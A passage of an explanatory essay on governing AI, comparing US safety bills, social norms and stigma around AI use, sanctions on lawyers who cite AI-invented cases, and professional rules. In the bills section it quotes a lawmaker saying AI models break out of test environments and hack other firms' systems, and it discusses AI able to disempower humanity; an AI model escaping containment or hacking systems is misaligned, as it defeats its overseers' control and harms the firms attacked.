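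| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block dangerous models | Independent organisations | Revised bill without a Republican co-sponsor |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced development | A new federal department | Announced in September |

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, whose introduction Targeted News Service reported, is closest to the way governments treat new medicines. A company may not release a model until it has approval, so official delay keeps the model off the market. If the government instead has only a power to block releases, the company may go ahead unless the government acts, so delay allows the release. Requiring approval is safer if one mistake could be catastrophic, but more expensive if most models turn out to be harmless.

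Schiff (2026) argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that Congress had already failed by leaving social media companies to regulate themselves. Rep. Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, said that AI companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other firms' systems (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Safety and consumer groups made a similar case in a letter to Senate leaders published by ARI (2026), which welcomed the companies' voluntary openness but said it reaches only as far as the companies allow.

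If models can do damage while their developers are still testing them, a check before public release comes too late. The SAFE AI Act handles this better than the MONITOR Act because evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally. Regulators could also limit how fast a model's capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let regulators ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most other measures would start only after 18 months, which even Hashim and colleagues, who strongly favour the bill, call a very long wait.

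Some critics doubt that officials can write suitable standards. According to Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which backed an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act, said that AI changes faster than any law and that fixed rules will not work. He prefers competing private verifiers who are held accountable for real-world results. Private verifiers may well adapt faster, but if AI companies can choose among them, a lenient one will attract more business.

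An approval rule also needs a competent regulator. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) thought an earlier plan for pre-release checks would constrain companies only to the extent that the government's AI testing centre had the staff and tools to keep up. An understaffed agency would either approve models it did not understand or delay safe ones for months. The institute added that, with only about five leading developers, government testing might be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors. This counts in favour of the SAFE AI Act's approach.

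None of these bills is likely to become law in its present form soon. This Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce whatever it has not passed. Democrats will then control Congress, but they will need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has told leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

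### Calls to prohibit superintelligence

Other people want to forbid the most powerful systems before anyone builds them. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it. More than 100,000 people signed the statement.

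Sanders and Casar propose a ban without such an end point in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It would cover any system that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could plan and carry out a way to disempower humanity. Work on other advanced AI would stop until a new federal department had rules in place. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

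Several employees of leading AI companies support the bill. One, the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the present course, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). If he is right, one hardly needs the argument about small probabilities to justify a ban. The article said the bill was unlikely to pass in a Congress that had struggled to agree even on much milder rules.

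The bill's definition is a serious weakness because some existing models arguably already match people across a broad range of tasks, so the bill could outlaw products that millions of people use for ordinary work. The part about disempowering humanity describes the danger much better, but a developer may learn that a system has this ability only after building it. A criminal law would have to forbid something that people can recognise beforehand, such as training a model above a certain size, and any such limit would also ban some harmless models.

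The ban would also apply only in the United States. The bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere. Without such agreements, a ban might mainly change which country builds the system first. The Future of Life Institute's version is easier to justify than a permanent ban because it would end if researchers solved the safety problem. However, courts could not apply the "broad scientific agreement" condition without a definition.

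## When social norms are enough

Most of what people do with AI has much lower stakes than a company building a superintelligence, which nobody expects disapproval alone to prevent. Conscience and the opinions of friends and colleagues already keep much of this lower-stakes use in check. Where they do this well enough, a ban adds expense and compulsion for little benefit.

### Shavell's comparison of law and morality

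*Law Versus Morality as Regulators of Conduct* (Shavell, 2002) compared law and morality as systems of incentives. Law works mainly by threatening penalties. Morality works through guilt and other people's disapproval for bad behavior, and through pride and praise for good behavior. Morality in this sense is much the same as a social norm. Shavell asked which of the two controls a given kind of conduct with less burden on society.

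A legislature can pass a statute within months, but parents and teachers need years to instil a moral rule. This is a serious drawback for norms about AI, because hardly any adult learned a rule about chatbots as a child.

Law can also be more precise than social norms. Parents teach small children not to lie, but they don't teach them the EU's rule on marking AI-generated images. People don't feel guilty about leaving out a marker, so companies need another reason to include one.

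Legal penalties can be much larger than moral ones, because a court can take away a person's savings or freedom. But guilt is more certain, because people who think they have done wrong feel it whether or not anyone else finds out. Neighbours can disapprove only if they notice the act, and a court can punish it only if the police prove it.

The people who enforce norms often have better information than a court would. A student's friends may know that she had a chatbot write her essay because her father was dying, and they can take that into account when they judge her. A court would need evidence, which someone would have to collect and others might dispute. But people easily find excuses for themselves, and gossips rarely hear both sides.

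Guilt and disapproval also don't require police, courts or prisons. But they cause suffering, sometimes to people who have harmed nobody, which is why Mill feared the tyranny of opinion as well as that of governments.

Social norms are unlikely to restrain people who have no scruples and don't care what others think of them. Weisberg (2003) raised this objection in *Norms and Criminal Law, and the Norms of Criminal Law Scholarship* against legal scholars who hoped to reduce crime by shaping norms. He argued that the criminals society most rightly fears are indifferent to norms or unable to obey them, so norms are useful mainly against minor crimes by people who otherwise care about their standing.

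Social norms are also weaker in firms. One employee designs a feature and another approves it, so each may feel responsible for only a small part of the harm. The shareholders who profit may never hear of the harm.

Shavell concluded that norms alone are enough when people gain little by behaving badly and the harm is modest. He concluded that law should support the norm when the gain and the harm are both often large, and should work alone when a rule is too technical for people to have moral feelings about it. He tentatively suggested that societies already follow roughly this pattern. *Norms in Law and Economics* similarly concludes that law matters only where self-interest and norms together give people too little reason to behave well.

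Some conduct with AI falls between Shavell's categories. A boy who makes a fake nude of a classmate for a laugh gains very little, and most boys would be too ashamed to do it. But the harm is so grave that even a few cases justify a ban. A pupil who has a chatbot do a dull worksheet may gain a free evening, and norms will often fail to stop him. A ban would still be a mistake, because the expense of prosecuting him would far outweigh the harm he does.

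### Three cases in numbers

In a simple formula of these factors, a person refrains from an act if the gain is less than their guilt plus the chance that others find out multiplied by how much their disapproval would hurt. A ban adds another term to the guilt and disapproval, which is the chance of punishment multiplied by the penalty. The numbers in the table are invented, and the points are an arbitrary unit.

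| Act | Gain | Guilt | Disapproval | Total from norms | Legal penalty | Total with a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing an AI-written condolence letter as one's own | 10 | 6 | 20% × 30 = 6 | 12 | No ban | 12 |
| Posting a sexual deepfake anonymously | 40 | 5 | 5% × 200 = 10 | 15 | 10% × 400 = 40 | 55 |
| Selling a nudification tool (a firm) | 1,000 | 0 | 100% × 100 = 100 | 100 | 50% × 3,000 = 1,500 | 1,600 |

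Using a chatbot would save the man with the condolence letter 10 points of trouble, but guilt and the risk of discovery add up to 12 points against it, so he writes the letter himself. If he felt only 3 points of guilt, the total against it would fall to 9 and he would use the chatbot. A ban could deter him again, but to enforce it the police would have to investigate private letters of sympathy.

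Some evidence supports the table's assumption that people would think badly of him if they knew. The psychologists Claessens, Veitch and Everett found that people judge others more harshly for using AI on social tasks than on practical ones such as writing code, according to the University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*. Using AI for a social task suggests that the person made less effort and cares less about the task and what it represents.

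The man who posts the deepfake would face much stronger disapproval, but he is anonymous, so he has only a 5% chance of ever experiencing it. Norms reduce his gain of 40 points by only 15. A ban deters him if he has a 10% chance of punishment. If the chance is only 5%, norms and the ban together take away 35 points and he goes ahead, so a severe penalty on paper is not enough. A man with 50 points of guilt would refrain without any law, and most men are probably more like him, so the ban is needed only to deter the others.

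Although the firm operates openly, public disapproval doesn't reduce its sales, because its customers want the product and the people who despise it were never going to buy anything. Only the penalty makes the business unprofitable. The formula also shows why the EU's low cap on fines for small companies matters. If a business makes €300,000 a year from a nudification tool, a €70,000 fine will not stop it, even if the fine is certain.

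### Honour, stigma and the best fine

The penalty from disapproval depends on how other people behave, although the table treats it as fixed. *Laws and Norms* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2025) models this mathematically. In the model, people differ in how much they care about others, and observers can't see this directly, so they infer it from what a person does.

Each person decides whether to do something that takes effort and benefits others. A person does it if

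*v* × *e* − *c* + *y* + *R* > 0.

Here *v* is how much the person cares, and *e* is how much the act appeals to someone who cares, which may depend on how much good it does. *c* is the burden of the effort, and *y* is the reward for acting or the penalty avoided. Honour depends on the average *v* of people who act, and stigma depends on the average *v* of people who do not. *R*, the gain in reputation from acting, is the first average minus the second, multiplied by the value people place on their reputation.

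Suppose an office has 100 employees, who can check their AI-written reports for mistakes or send them unchecked. Ten employees score 0 for consideration, 80 score 5 and 10 score 10. If only the ten least considerate skip the checks, those who skip average 0 and the rest average 5.6. Anyone who sends an unchecked report looks very bad. If only the ten most considerate check, they average 10 and the rest average 4.4. The difference is again 5.6, but now it comes mainly from admiration for the few who check. If the ten most considerate and half the middle group check, those who check average 6 and those who don't average 4. The difference is only 2, because colleagues can now infer little about someone from an unchecked report.

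Disapproval and admiration are weakest when good and bad conduct are both common. Bénabou and Tirole prove that this holds generally when most people are near the middle and few are at the extremes.

The best fine is smaller when an act also damages the person's reputation. Economists usually recommend a fine equal to the harm an act does to others. Suppose an unchecked report wastes $100 of colleagues' time, and each point of difference in reputation is worth $10. When nearly everyone checks, an employee who doesn't already loses $56 in reputation. A $100 fine would bring the employee's total loss to $156, which is more than the harm done. The best fine is therefore $44, the harm minus the loss of reputation. When half the office checks, the loss of reputation is only $20, so the best fine rises to $80. If fines are expensive to collect, the best fine is lower still.

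The employee's loss of reputation doesn't count as another harm to society because reputation in the model is relative. When one employee looks worse, the others look better by comparison, and the gains and losses cancel out.

The model suits unchecked reports better than sexual deepfakes because the offender's convenience counts as a benefit that society should weigh. Few people think the law should aim for the number of deepfakes at which the makers' enjoyment balances the victims' distress. But in both cases, disapproval loses much of its force once the conduct is common, so a school most needs formal penalties when many boys already share fake nudes.

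### What a law reveals

People may also learn from a new law. Lawmakers often know more than the public about, for example, how many people evade a tax or how much damage a chemical does, so people can treat a penalty as a clue to how common or harmful the conduct is. This is one source of a law's expressive effect, its influence on what people think is right or normal apart from the penalties it threatens.

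According to Bénabou and Tirole, the effect of a severe law depends on what people learn from it. If they conclude that an act is more harmful than they thought, those who care about others have more reason to avoid it, and lawmakers should set a higher penalty than they otherwise would. But a severe law can also lead people to conclude that bad conduct is widespread and that others are less decent than everyone supposed, which weakens the norm. In that case, lawmakers should choose a lighter penalty and rely more on the norm.

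If a university announces automatic expulsion for using a chatbot in an exam, students may conclude that the university considers this a serious offence, but they may also conclude that many students have already done it.

Bénabou and Tirole cite evidence of both effects. In one experiment, two players each chose how much effort to put into a shared task. When a third person who had watched an earlier round imposed penalties for slacking, players who had worked hard became pessimistic about their partners and worked less. In Britain, by contrast, COVID-19 lockdown rules raised the share of people who believed most others approved of social distancing. That change in belief, rather than the weakly enforced rules, was associated with people moving around less.

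An unpopular law can do lasting damage to a norm. Between 1990 and 1993, local councils in England and Wales collected a poll tax that many people thought unfair. Evasion of local taxes rose from about 3% to about 15%, and was still above its old level in 2009, long after the government had returned to a property tax. A legislature that passes a foolish rule about AI may therefore weaken respect for its sensible ones, though this inference rests on one tax.

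The way lawmakers present a law can influence, but not dictate, what people conclude from it. A minister who introduces a ban on nudification tools by describing what happened to the victims draws attention to the harm. One who says that boys everywhere are using the tools suggests that using them is normal.

### Measuring the effect of law on norms

It is hard to tell whether laws change norms, because changes in norms also produce laws. Bilz and Nadler, in *Law, Psychology, and Morality*, give the example of dog owners who pick up after their pets. City rules may have taught them to do it, or cities may have adopted the rules because people already expected it. Sceptics think law usually just reflects moral views that people already hold.

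Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger (2023), in *Law and Norms*, used laws with exact limits to isolate the effect of law on opinion, in experiments with about 7,000 people in Britain, the United States and China. In one story, a shopkeeper sells alcohol to a young man known as a local vandal. Some participants read that the customer was 18 years and one month old, and others that he was 17 years and 11 months. Alcohol affects a person in much the same way at both ages, so if opinion of the sale changes suddenly at 18, the law is the likely cause.

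The researchers offered participants money for correctly guessing how most other people would rate the shopkeeper's conduct, in order to measure the social norm and not just each person's private opinion. The ratings ran from +1 for "very socially appropriate" to −1 for "very socially inappropriate", with two steps in between.

Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger (2021) report the detailed British results in a working paper with the same title. When the customer's age fell just below 18, the average rating dropped by between 0.86 and 1.10, depending on the sample, which is more than one full step on the scale. The drops were similar for an adult who has sex with someone just under the age of consent and for a traveller who brings slightly too much undeclared cash into the country.

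The law had less influence on norms about driving. Ratings fell by 0.38 to 0.61 when a driver's blood alcohol passed the legal limit. The speed limit had no statistically clear effect among students, but it did among the general public. Participants thought that drivers often break these limits by accident and that the police find it hard to measure the offence exactly. Such an offence reveals less about a person's character than a shopkeeper's decision to sell to a customer he has found to be underage.

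Lane and colleagues also tested whether any number in a story could change the ratings. They gave other participants stories in which scientists, campaigners or a group of friends argued for a different limit, and these limits did not produce similar drops. *Equal before the (expressive power of) law?* (Goerges, Lane and colleagues, 2023) reports a later experiment with about 4,000 people, which again found that laws influence norms, with little difference by gender or race.

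These are strong results about judgements, but participants were judging imaginary people and might not act in line with those judgements themselves. None of the stories concerned AI. Still, the contrast with driving suggests which AI laws are likely to influence norms. A ban on making nudes of classmates resembles the alcohol law, because nobody makes one by accident. A ban on flattery by chatbots is more like a speed limit, because a company can break it without meaning to and nobody can say exactly where flattery begins.

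### Sticky norms

A law has little influence if the people who are supposed to enforce it disagree with it. In 2000 the legal scholar Dan Kahan called this the problem of sticky norms. His examples included date rape, domestic violence and drunk driving, which legislators had begun to punish much more severely than many people thought right.

Police officers, prosecutors, jurors and judges generally want to do their duty, but they have their own views about what an offender deserves. Most of them will apply a law that is slightly harsher than those views, but if it is much harsher, police may ignore complaints and jurors may acquit people who are plainly guilty. The public then sees offenders go free and concludes that the conduct is not so bad, so the severe law strengthens the norm it was meant to change.

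Kahan recommended that legislators use "gentle nudges" instead of "hard shoves", beginning with a penalty that officials are willing to impose. As convictions become routine, more people come to see the conduct as wrong, and legislators can raise the penalty with less resistance.

Sexual deepfakes may well have this problem. Few people would defend them openly, but some officials do not take them seriously. Police in Rio de Janeiro, for example, told the journalist Julie that she was overreacting. An officer who sees the pictures as a prank will be reluctant to give a 14-year-old a record as a sex offender. Britain's approach fits Kahan's advice fairly well, since making a sexual deepfake of an adult carries a lighter penalty than sharing one.

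Kahan's method gives less protection to people who are harmed while opinion is catching up. It also requires legislators to know how far ahead of opinion they are. Weisberg, who discusses Kahan's work at length, complained that some scholars of norms claimed an almost prophetic ability to read a community's values. Legislators can avoid this mistake if, before choosing a penalty, they ask police officers and potential jurors which penalties they would support.

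### How people judge colleagues who use AI

Using AI at work is a useful test of norms because it is usually legal and people disagree about it. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 people. Participants expected others to think them less competent and less motivated if they used AI at work, and they were right. In a hiring task from *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2024), people who did not use AI themselves were less likely to hire someone who did.

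Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) found a similar penalty among programmers in *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*. They asked 1,026 engineers to review code that another engineer had supposedly written. Everyone saw the same code, but reviewers who believed the engineer had used AI rated the engineer's competence 9% lower. The penalty was larger for women and older workers.

This judgement is partly reasonable, because good code is weaker evidence of an engineer's own skill if the engineer had help. But that cannot explain why women and older workers are judged more harshly for using the same help. Skill without AI also matters little to an employer whose staff will always have AI available.

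The penalty for using AI seems to disappear where everyone uses it. *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026) studied code reviewers who used AI every day and found no sign of a penalty as large as the one in the earlier experiment. It offers two explanations, that the reviewers were used to AI and that the description of the code named a human author who remained responsible for it. Even in the earlier experiment, reviewers who had adopted AI did not mark others down for using it.

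Guilt and regret about using AI may also depend on whether its use is normal. Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025), in *Would I regret being different?*, asked people to imagine that they were new employees whose report had disappointed a client. Participants reported more regret if they had relied on an AI tool than if they had consulted a senior analyst. The difference was smaller when they were told that using AI was normal in the firm.

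Norms against ordinary AI use may fade quickly as more people use AI. That is a reason not to turn them into law, since a statute based on the attitudes of 2025 could soon punish something that nearly everyone does. Norms can also be ineffective while people still hold them.

### The penalty for honesty

People who disclose that they used AI are often trusted less for it, even though most people would say they should be open about it. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found this effect in 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. A summary of their paper adds that the loss of trust was smaller among people who like technology but did not vanish, and that it occurred whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory.

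The University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI* explains that people who kept quiet and were then exposed lost even more trust. So the choice depends on the chance of exposure. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a person loses 10 points of trust by disclosing and 25 by being exposed. Someone who cares only about losing as little trust as possible will stay quiet if the chance of exposure is below 40%, because 40% of 25 is 10. For an AI-written email, the chance is probably far below that.

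An employer could add a 20-point penalty for concealment. People who were exposed would then lose 45 points, and disclosing would be the better choice once the chance of exposure passed about 22%. But if colleagues stopped thinking less of people who disclosed, disclosing would be the better choice at any chance of exposure, and nobody would have to investigate emails.

Freelancers have especially strong reasons to hide their use of AI. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026) points out that their future work depends on clients' public reviews and platform scores. In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026), some people said they would tell colleagues but not clients, and one would "probably be ashamed to admit using the tools". Others would disclose it if they could explain how little the AI had done, because they feared that a simple label would make people think they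 had done no work.

The penalty can also discourage people from using AI that would help them. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) found that workers hired for a task relied less on AI recommendations when they believed a manager would see how much they had used them. The same workers later ranked other workers' profiles and were paid for predicting who would do well. They ranked heavy AI users lower, although they had just been in the same position. This suggests that people may enforce a norm even if they dislike it.

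### Hidden use and mistaken beliefs

For *Stuck in a Spiral*, Hamilton, Nnam and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 computing students at four American universities. Most hid their use of AI from classmates and teachers. They switched tabs when a professor walked past, or turned down the brightness of their screens. One student said she would not use ChatGPT in front of strangers because she judged classmates who used it.

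Shame did not stop the students from using AI. Several described a cycle of using it, feeling bad, resolving to stop and then using it again when the next deadline arrived. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that shame and guilt had more effect on whether students let others see their AI use than on whether they used it. This happened even in courses that allowed AI. One student was too embarrassed to go to his professor's office hours and asked a chatbot instead, so shame increased his use of AI. Users of companion apps who hide their conversations to escape stigma may be in a similar position.

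Nineteen students are too few to show how common this is, and all of them were describing their own behaviour, perhaps inaccurately. But their accounts show how a norm can cause harm without preventing the conduct it condemns.

If everyone hides the same habit, each person may think few others have it, an error psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. Suppose 15 students in a class of 20 use AI but only three do so openly. A student who uses AI will see only those three and may conclude that she is unusually weak or dishonest. She then hides her own use, and the next student makes the same mistake. Hamilton and colleagues think their interviews fit this pattern, but they did not measure what students believed about each other.

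Researchers have found that people misjudge what their peers approve of. Bénabou and Tirole describe a study in which American students overestimated how much their peers approved of drinking. In Saudi Arabia, men greatly underestimated how many other men in their social circle approved of wives working outside the home. When researchers told them the true figure, more of them let their own wives do so. Neither case required changing the law or anyone's private opinion.

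A teacher could do the same with an anonymous survey of how students use AI and what they think of it. Hamilton and colleagues also suggest that teachers and students write the rules for AI together, so that nobody has to guess what the rest of the class considers cheating. Openness may help at work too. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026) found that people who imagined using AI for a task became less inclined to ask colleagues for help. This effect may have been weaker when colleagues could see who was using AI.

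However, people have to believe the figures. Bénabou and Tirole warn that an authority has an incentive to publish good news about people's conduct and withhold the bad, so a sensible audience will discount what it says. True figures about harmful conduct can also do damage. A head teacher who announces that one boy in ten has made a fake nude may make the others think it is normal. If a survey finds that nearly all the pupils despise the practice, it would be better to announce that.

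## Professional codes, liability and gatekeepers

An honest survey can correct what students believe about each other, but it will not restrain a student who doesn't care what the others think. A profession has a stronger hold on its members. It controls who can join, so every member has spent years qualifying and has something to lose. Members can recognise bad work that a client would miss, and the profession can end the career of someone who keeps producing it.

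Part of this power comes from the state. Losing a law licence matters because it is illegal to represent clients without one. Programmers' associations have codes of ethics too, but a programmer who is expelled can still work as a programmer.

### Lawyers who cite invented cases

When a lawyer asks a chatbot for precedents, it may invent some, with realistic names, dates and judges. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the lawyers for a man suing an airline cited nine cases that ChatGPT had made up, and went on defending them after the court raised doubts. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty. Rodriguez (2026), in *Harboring No Hallucinations*, points out that the client suffered too, because the law on his deadline for suing was unsettled and his lawyers wasted the chance to argue the point with real cases.

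Invented cases also harm opponents and courts. A federal court in Florida ordered one lawyer to pay the other side $85,567.75, mostly for time spent answering filings that cited them. In a Georgia divorce case, the trial judge signed an order, drafted by the husband's lawyer, that relied on cases that did not exist.

In July 2024, the American Bar Association issued Formal Opinion 512, which applied lawyers' existing duties, such as competence, confidentiality and honesty towards courts, to generative AI. It requires managers of law firms to set clear policies on using the technology, and makes the amount of checking depend on the tool and the task. The opinion is only advisory, since courts and state authorities discipline lawyers, but it left little doubt that lawyers are responsible for whatever they file.

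The French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, gives the latest count as 2,203 matters worldwide, 1,264 of them from 2026. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted the American entries that involved lawyers and found 4 in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 by 12 October 2026.

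### Have sanctions reduced the problem?

Rodriguez concludes from the federal cases that sanctions have failed to deter lawyers, and some judges agree. One Indiana judge wrote that earlier penalties had "evidently failed to act as a deterrent".

The count alone cannot prove this, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI. At the pace of its first nine months, 2026 would end with about 460 American cases involving lawyers, a little more than twice the figure for 2025. That would mean lawyers were about as careful as before if their use of AI also doubled, and more careful if it tripled. Judges have also learned to look for invented cases, which raises the count even if lawyers behave no worse. The legal writer Bryan Garner, in *Bryan Garner on the discipline of getting caught*, notes that no bar survey tracks how carefully lawyers check their citations. Sanctions have not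 stopped lawyers from citing invented cases, but they may have slowed the practice.

There are good reasons to think they could do more. Rodriguez relies on a standard theory that punishment deters when it is certain, severe and swift. Punishment is currently far from certain. Some judges only warn the lawyer. In the federal courts of New York, Connecticut and Vermont, a judge who acts without a request from the other side must find bad faith before imposing sanctions under the usual rule. One lawyer there cited three invented cases in a filing and escaped sanctions because he honestly believed a skilled colleague had found them.

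Fines are also small. In the cases Rodriguez reviewed, penalties on individual lawyers ranged from $250 to $7,500, although orders to pay an opponent's fees were often much larger. Vaquill found a median of $3,000 among the American entries that list a sum of money. Suppose a lawyer can save two hours, worth $600, by not checking a brief. If the only risk is a $3,000 fine, skipping the check saves money on average unless the chance of a fine is above 20%. If the risk is instead a suspension that would cost $60,000 in lost work, checking is worthwhile once the chance of suspension is above 1%.

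Professions strengthen a norm most through their power to interrupt or end a career, and authorities have begun to use that power. In July 2026 a Canadian tribunal suspended a sole practitioner for six months because she presented invented cases and then misled the court and her regulator about them, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Canadian lawyer 'misled court on AI use'* (2026). But Vaquill found a professional sanction recorded in only 116 of 587 American entries involving lawyers, or about one in five.

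In many workplaces, people who disclose that they used AI often lose trust, but judges have said they would punish lawyers less for owning up promptly. A federal appeals court fined one lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. Another held in June 2026 that a lawyer may not quietly replace an invented case with a real one and must tell the court where the error came from.

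Heavier penalties do little to prevent mistakes by lawyers who don't know the risk or have no time to deal with it. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examined 114 American cases up to October 2025 and found that 90% of the law firms involved had no more than 25 lawyers, and half were solo practices. Most American law firms are small, so these figures do not prove that their lawyers are more careless. But a lawyer who works alone has no colleague to check a brief before it is filed.

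Other members of the profession can do some of the checking. A lawyer's opponent knows the field, reads the brief closely and benefits from finding mistakes. When a Minnesota lawyer failed to notice that the cases his opponent cited did not exist, the court complained that it should not be "the last line of defense", according to the ABA Journal. The court did not punish the lawyer, since he had cited no false cases himself.

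An invented case is easy to catch because nobody can find it. It takes much longer to notice that a real case does not support the point a lawyer cites it for, and Demir reports that 933 matters in the database involved this kind of error. Garner doubts that fear of exposure will make lawyers more careful about errors that are hard to expose.

Software could make it more likely that lawyers who file wrong citations are caught. Demir gave ten AI models passages from court opinions that cited an earlier case, removed the note on what that case had decided, and asked the models to choose the missing note from a list. In 1,670 passages the right answer was not on the list, and the models should have said so, but the six chatbot-style models picked a wrong answer between 38% and 86% of the time. The best of the six made half as many wrong citations when its answer was accepted only if a second,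 cheaper type of model agreed. A court that ran a similar check on every brief would still need people to review the results, but the checks would probably deter careless lawyers more than a larger fine that few of them expect to pay.

None of this applies to people who represent themselves. They account for 885 of the 1,492 American entries in Vaquill's count, more than lawyers do. They have no licence to lose, and *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) points out that they usually lack access to commercial legal databases and may not know that a chatbot can invent a case.

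### Research papers and AI authors

Research is less formally regulated than law. Nobody needs a licence to write a paper, and researchers control quality mainly by deciding what to publish, whom to hire and whose work to take seriously. AI has strained these controls because it produces papers much faster than people can read them.

On 1 October 2026, arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before peer review, limited each submitter to two papers a month. In its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv called the limit a stopgap and said monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September. Its moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Submissions rose again in October, to a record 42,152, Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

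The limit may still have had an effect despite that rise of about 4%, since October might have been even busier without it. But it only affects people who would otherwise have posted three or more papers a month, and five colleagues who take turns can still post ten. It also treats a careful researcher with three good papers the same as someone who has generated thirty poor ones.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, tried to use authors' reputations as well as a limit on submissions. According to its committee's *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), authors may submit at most five papers, and the submissions are public and carry the authors' names. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. The committee was concerned that people could now write papers on important problems without understanding them. To test for understanding directly, it requires a video with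 each submission in which an author explains the work.

The two previous conferences each drew about 800 submissions, and the public list for 2027 showed 1,665. Publicity evidently did not deter many people, perhaps because AI had helped them solve more problems and they had nothing to be ashamed of. If so, the rules should not aim to limit the number of papers, and should be judged by whether authors understand what they submit.

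Researchers who submit large numbers of papers to a conference usually want jobs and promotion, so another remedy is to stop rewarding quantity. Lance Fortnow reported in *How Will We Judge?* (2026) that a group of theory professors had urged hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, alongside earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them. A fourth paper from that period would not help the candidate. This would probably work better than arXiv's limit if enough universities adopted it, though a university that ignored it would lose little.

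The rule on authorship has held up better, at least in journals. In 2023 the Committee on Publication Ethics, whose guidance many academic publishers follow, said that an AI tool cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for the work. Journals widely adopted this position, and editors can enforce it by checking the author list.

AI companies can publish mathematics without journals, however. OpenAI signs its papers as a company and Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026). Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for humans. The disagreement arises partly because an author's name both gives credit for a result and identifies who must answer for mistakes. A paper can describe how much a model contributed without calling it an author, but readers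 still need a person or company to answer for the paper. A law is unnecessary because a misleading list of authors rarely harms anyone enough to justify one, and mathematicians can refuse to cite or hire people who abuse the convention.

### When the law reserves work for a profession

Sometimes the state goes beyond backing a profession's discipline and forbids AI from doing the profession's work. In August 2025 Illinois enacted the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. Therapists may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and, if the client consents, keeping records of sessions. They may not let it talk to clients as a therapist would or make treatment decisions. A company that offers AI therapy to the public can be fined up to $10,000 per violation.

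The argument for this law is much like the argument for licensing therapists. Someone in despair is poorly placed to judge advice, and bad advice can be fatal. A therapist has trained under supervision, must keep clients' secrets and can lose the right to practise. A chatbot has no licence for a regulator to take away. Clients may also wrongly believe that a product described as therapy comes with these protections, and to the extent that the law guards against this mistake, it is soft paternalism.

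The main argument against it is that many people who need a therapist can't afford one or have to wait months, so their alternative to a chatbot may be no help at all. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College (2025) tested a chatbot built for therapy on 210 adults. After four weeks, people who used it had improved more than people on a waiting list. This evidence is promising but limited, since researchers monitored the conversations and the trial did not compare the chatbot with a human therapist. Professions also have an interest in keeping out cheaper competitors, so legislators should not simply take therapists' word for how dangerous chatbots are.

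The Illinois law also depends heavily on what a company calls its product. A general chatbot that does not claim to offer therapy can still comfort people. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that Ash, an app built for mental health support, had closed to users in Illinois, and that its maker complained that the law left general chatbots alone. The law may make people less safe if they turn to a general chatbot instead of a specialised app.

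A better law would ban companies from presenting a chatbot as a licensed therapist, because that deceives people, but would allow a specialised product onto the market once trials had shown it to be safe and useful. Illinois law has no such exception, so a chatbot could not legally act as a therapist there even if it outperformed most therapists.

### Shavell's four factors

Where no profession controls an activity, the threat of a lawsuit may still make people careful. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell compared liability with safety rules that the state sets in advance, and argued that the choice between them depends on four factors.

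The choice between liability and regulation depends partly on who knows more about the risk. A company usually understands its own product better than an official does, and if it has to pay for injuries, it will look for the cheapest way to prevent them. This favours liability. A regulator may know more when discovering a danger takes years of expensive research, because no single company would pay for that research.

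It also matters whether the company could pay for the harm. Suppose a company with $1 million in assets can spend $100,000 to remove a 1% chance of causing $50 million in damage. The precaution is worth taking, because the expected damage is $500,000. But the company can lose at most $1 million, so its own expected loss is only $10,000, and it saves money by doing nothing. A safety rule would solve this problem if the state enforced it before any damage occurred.

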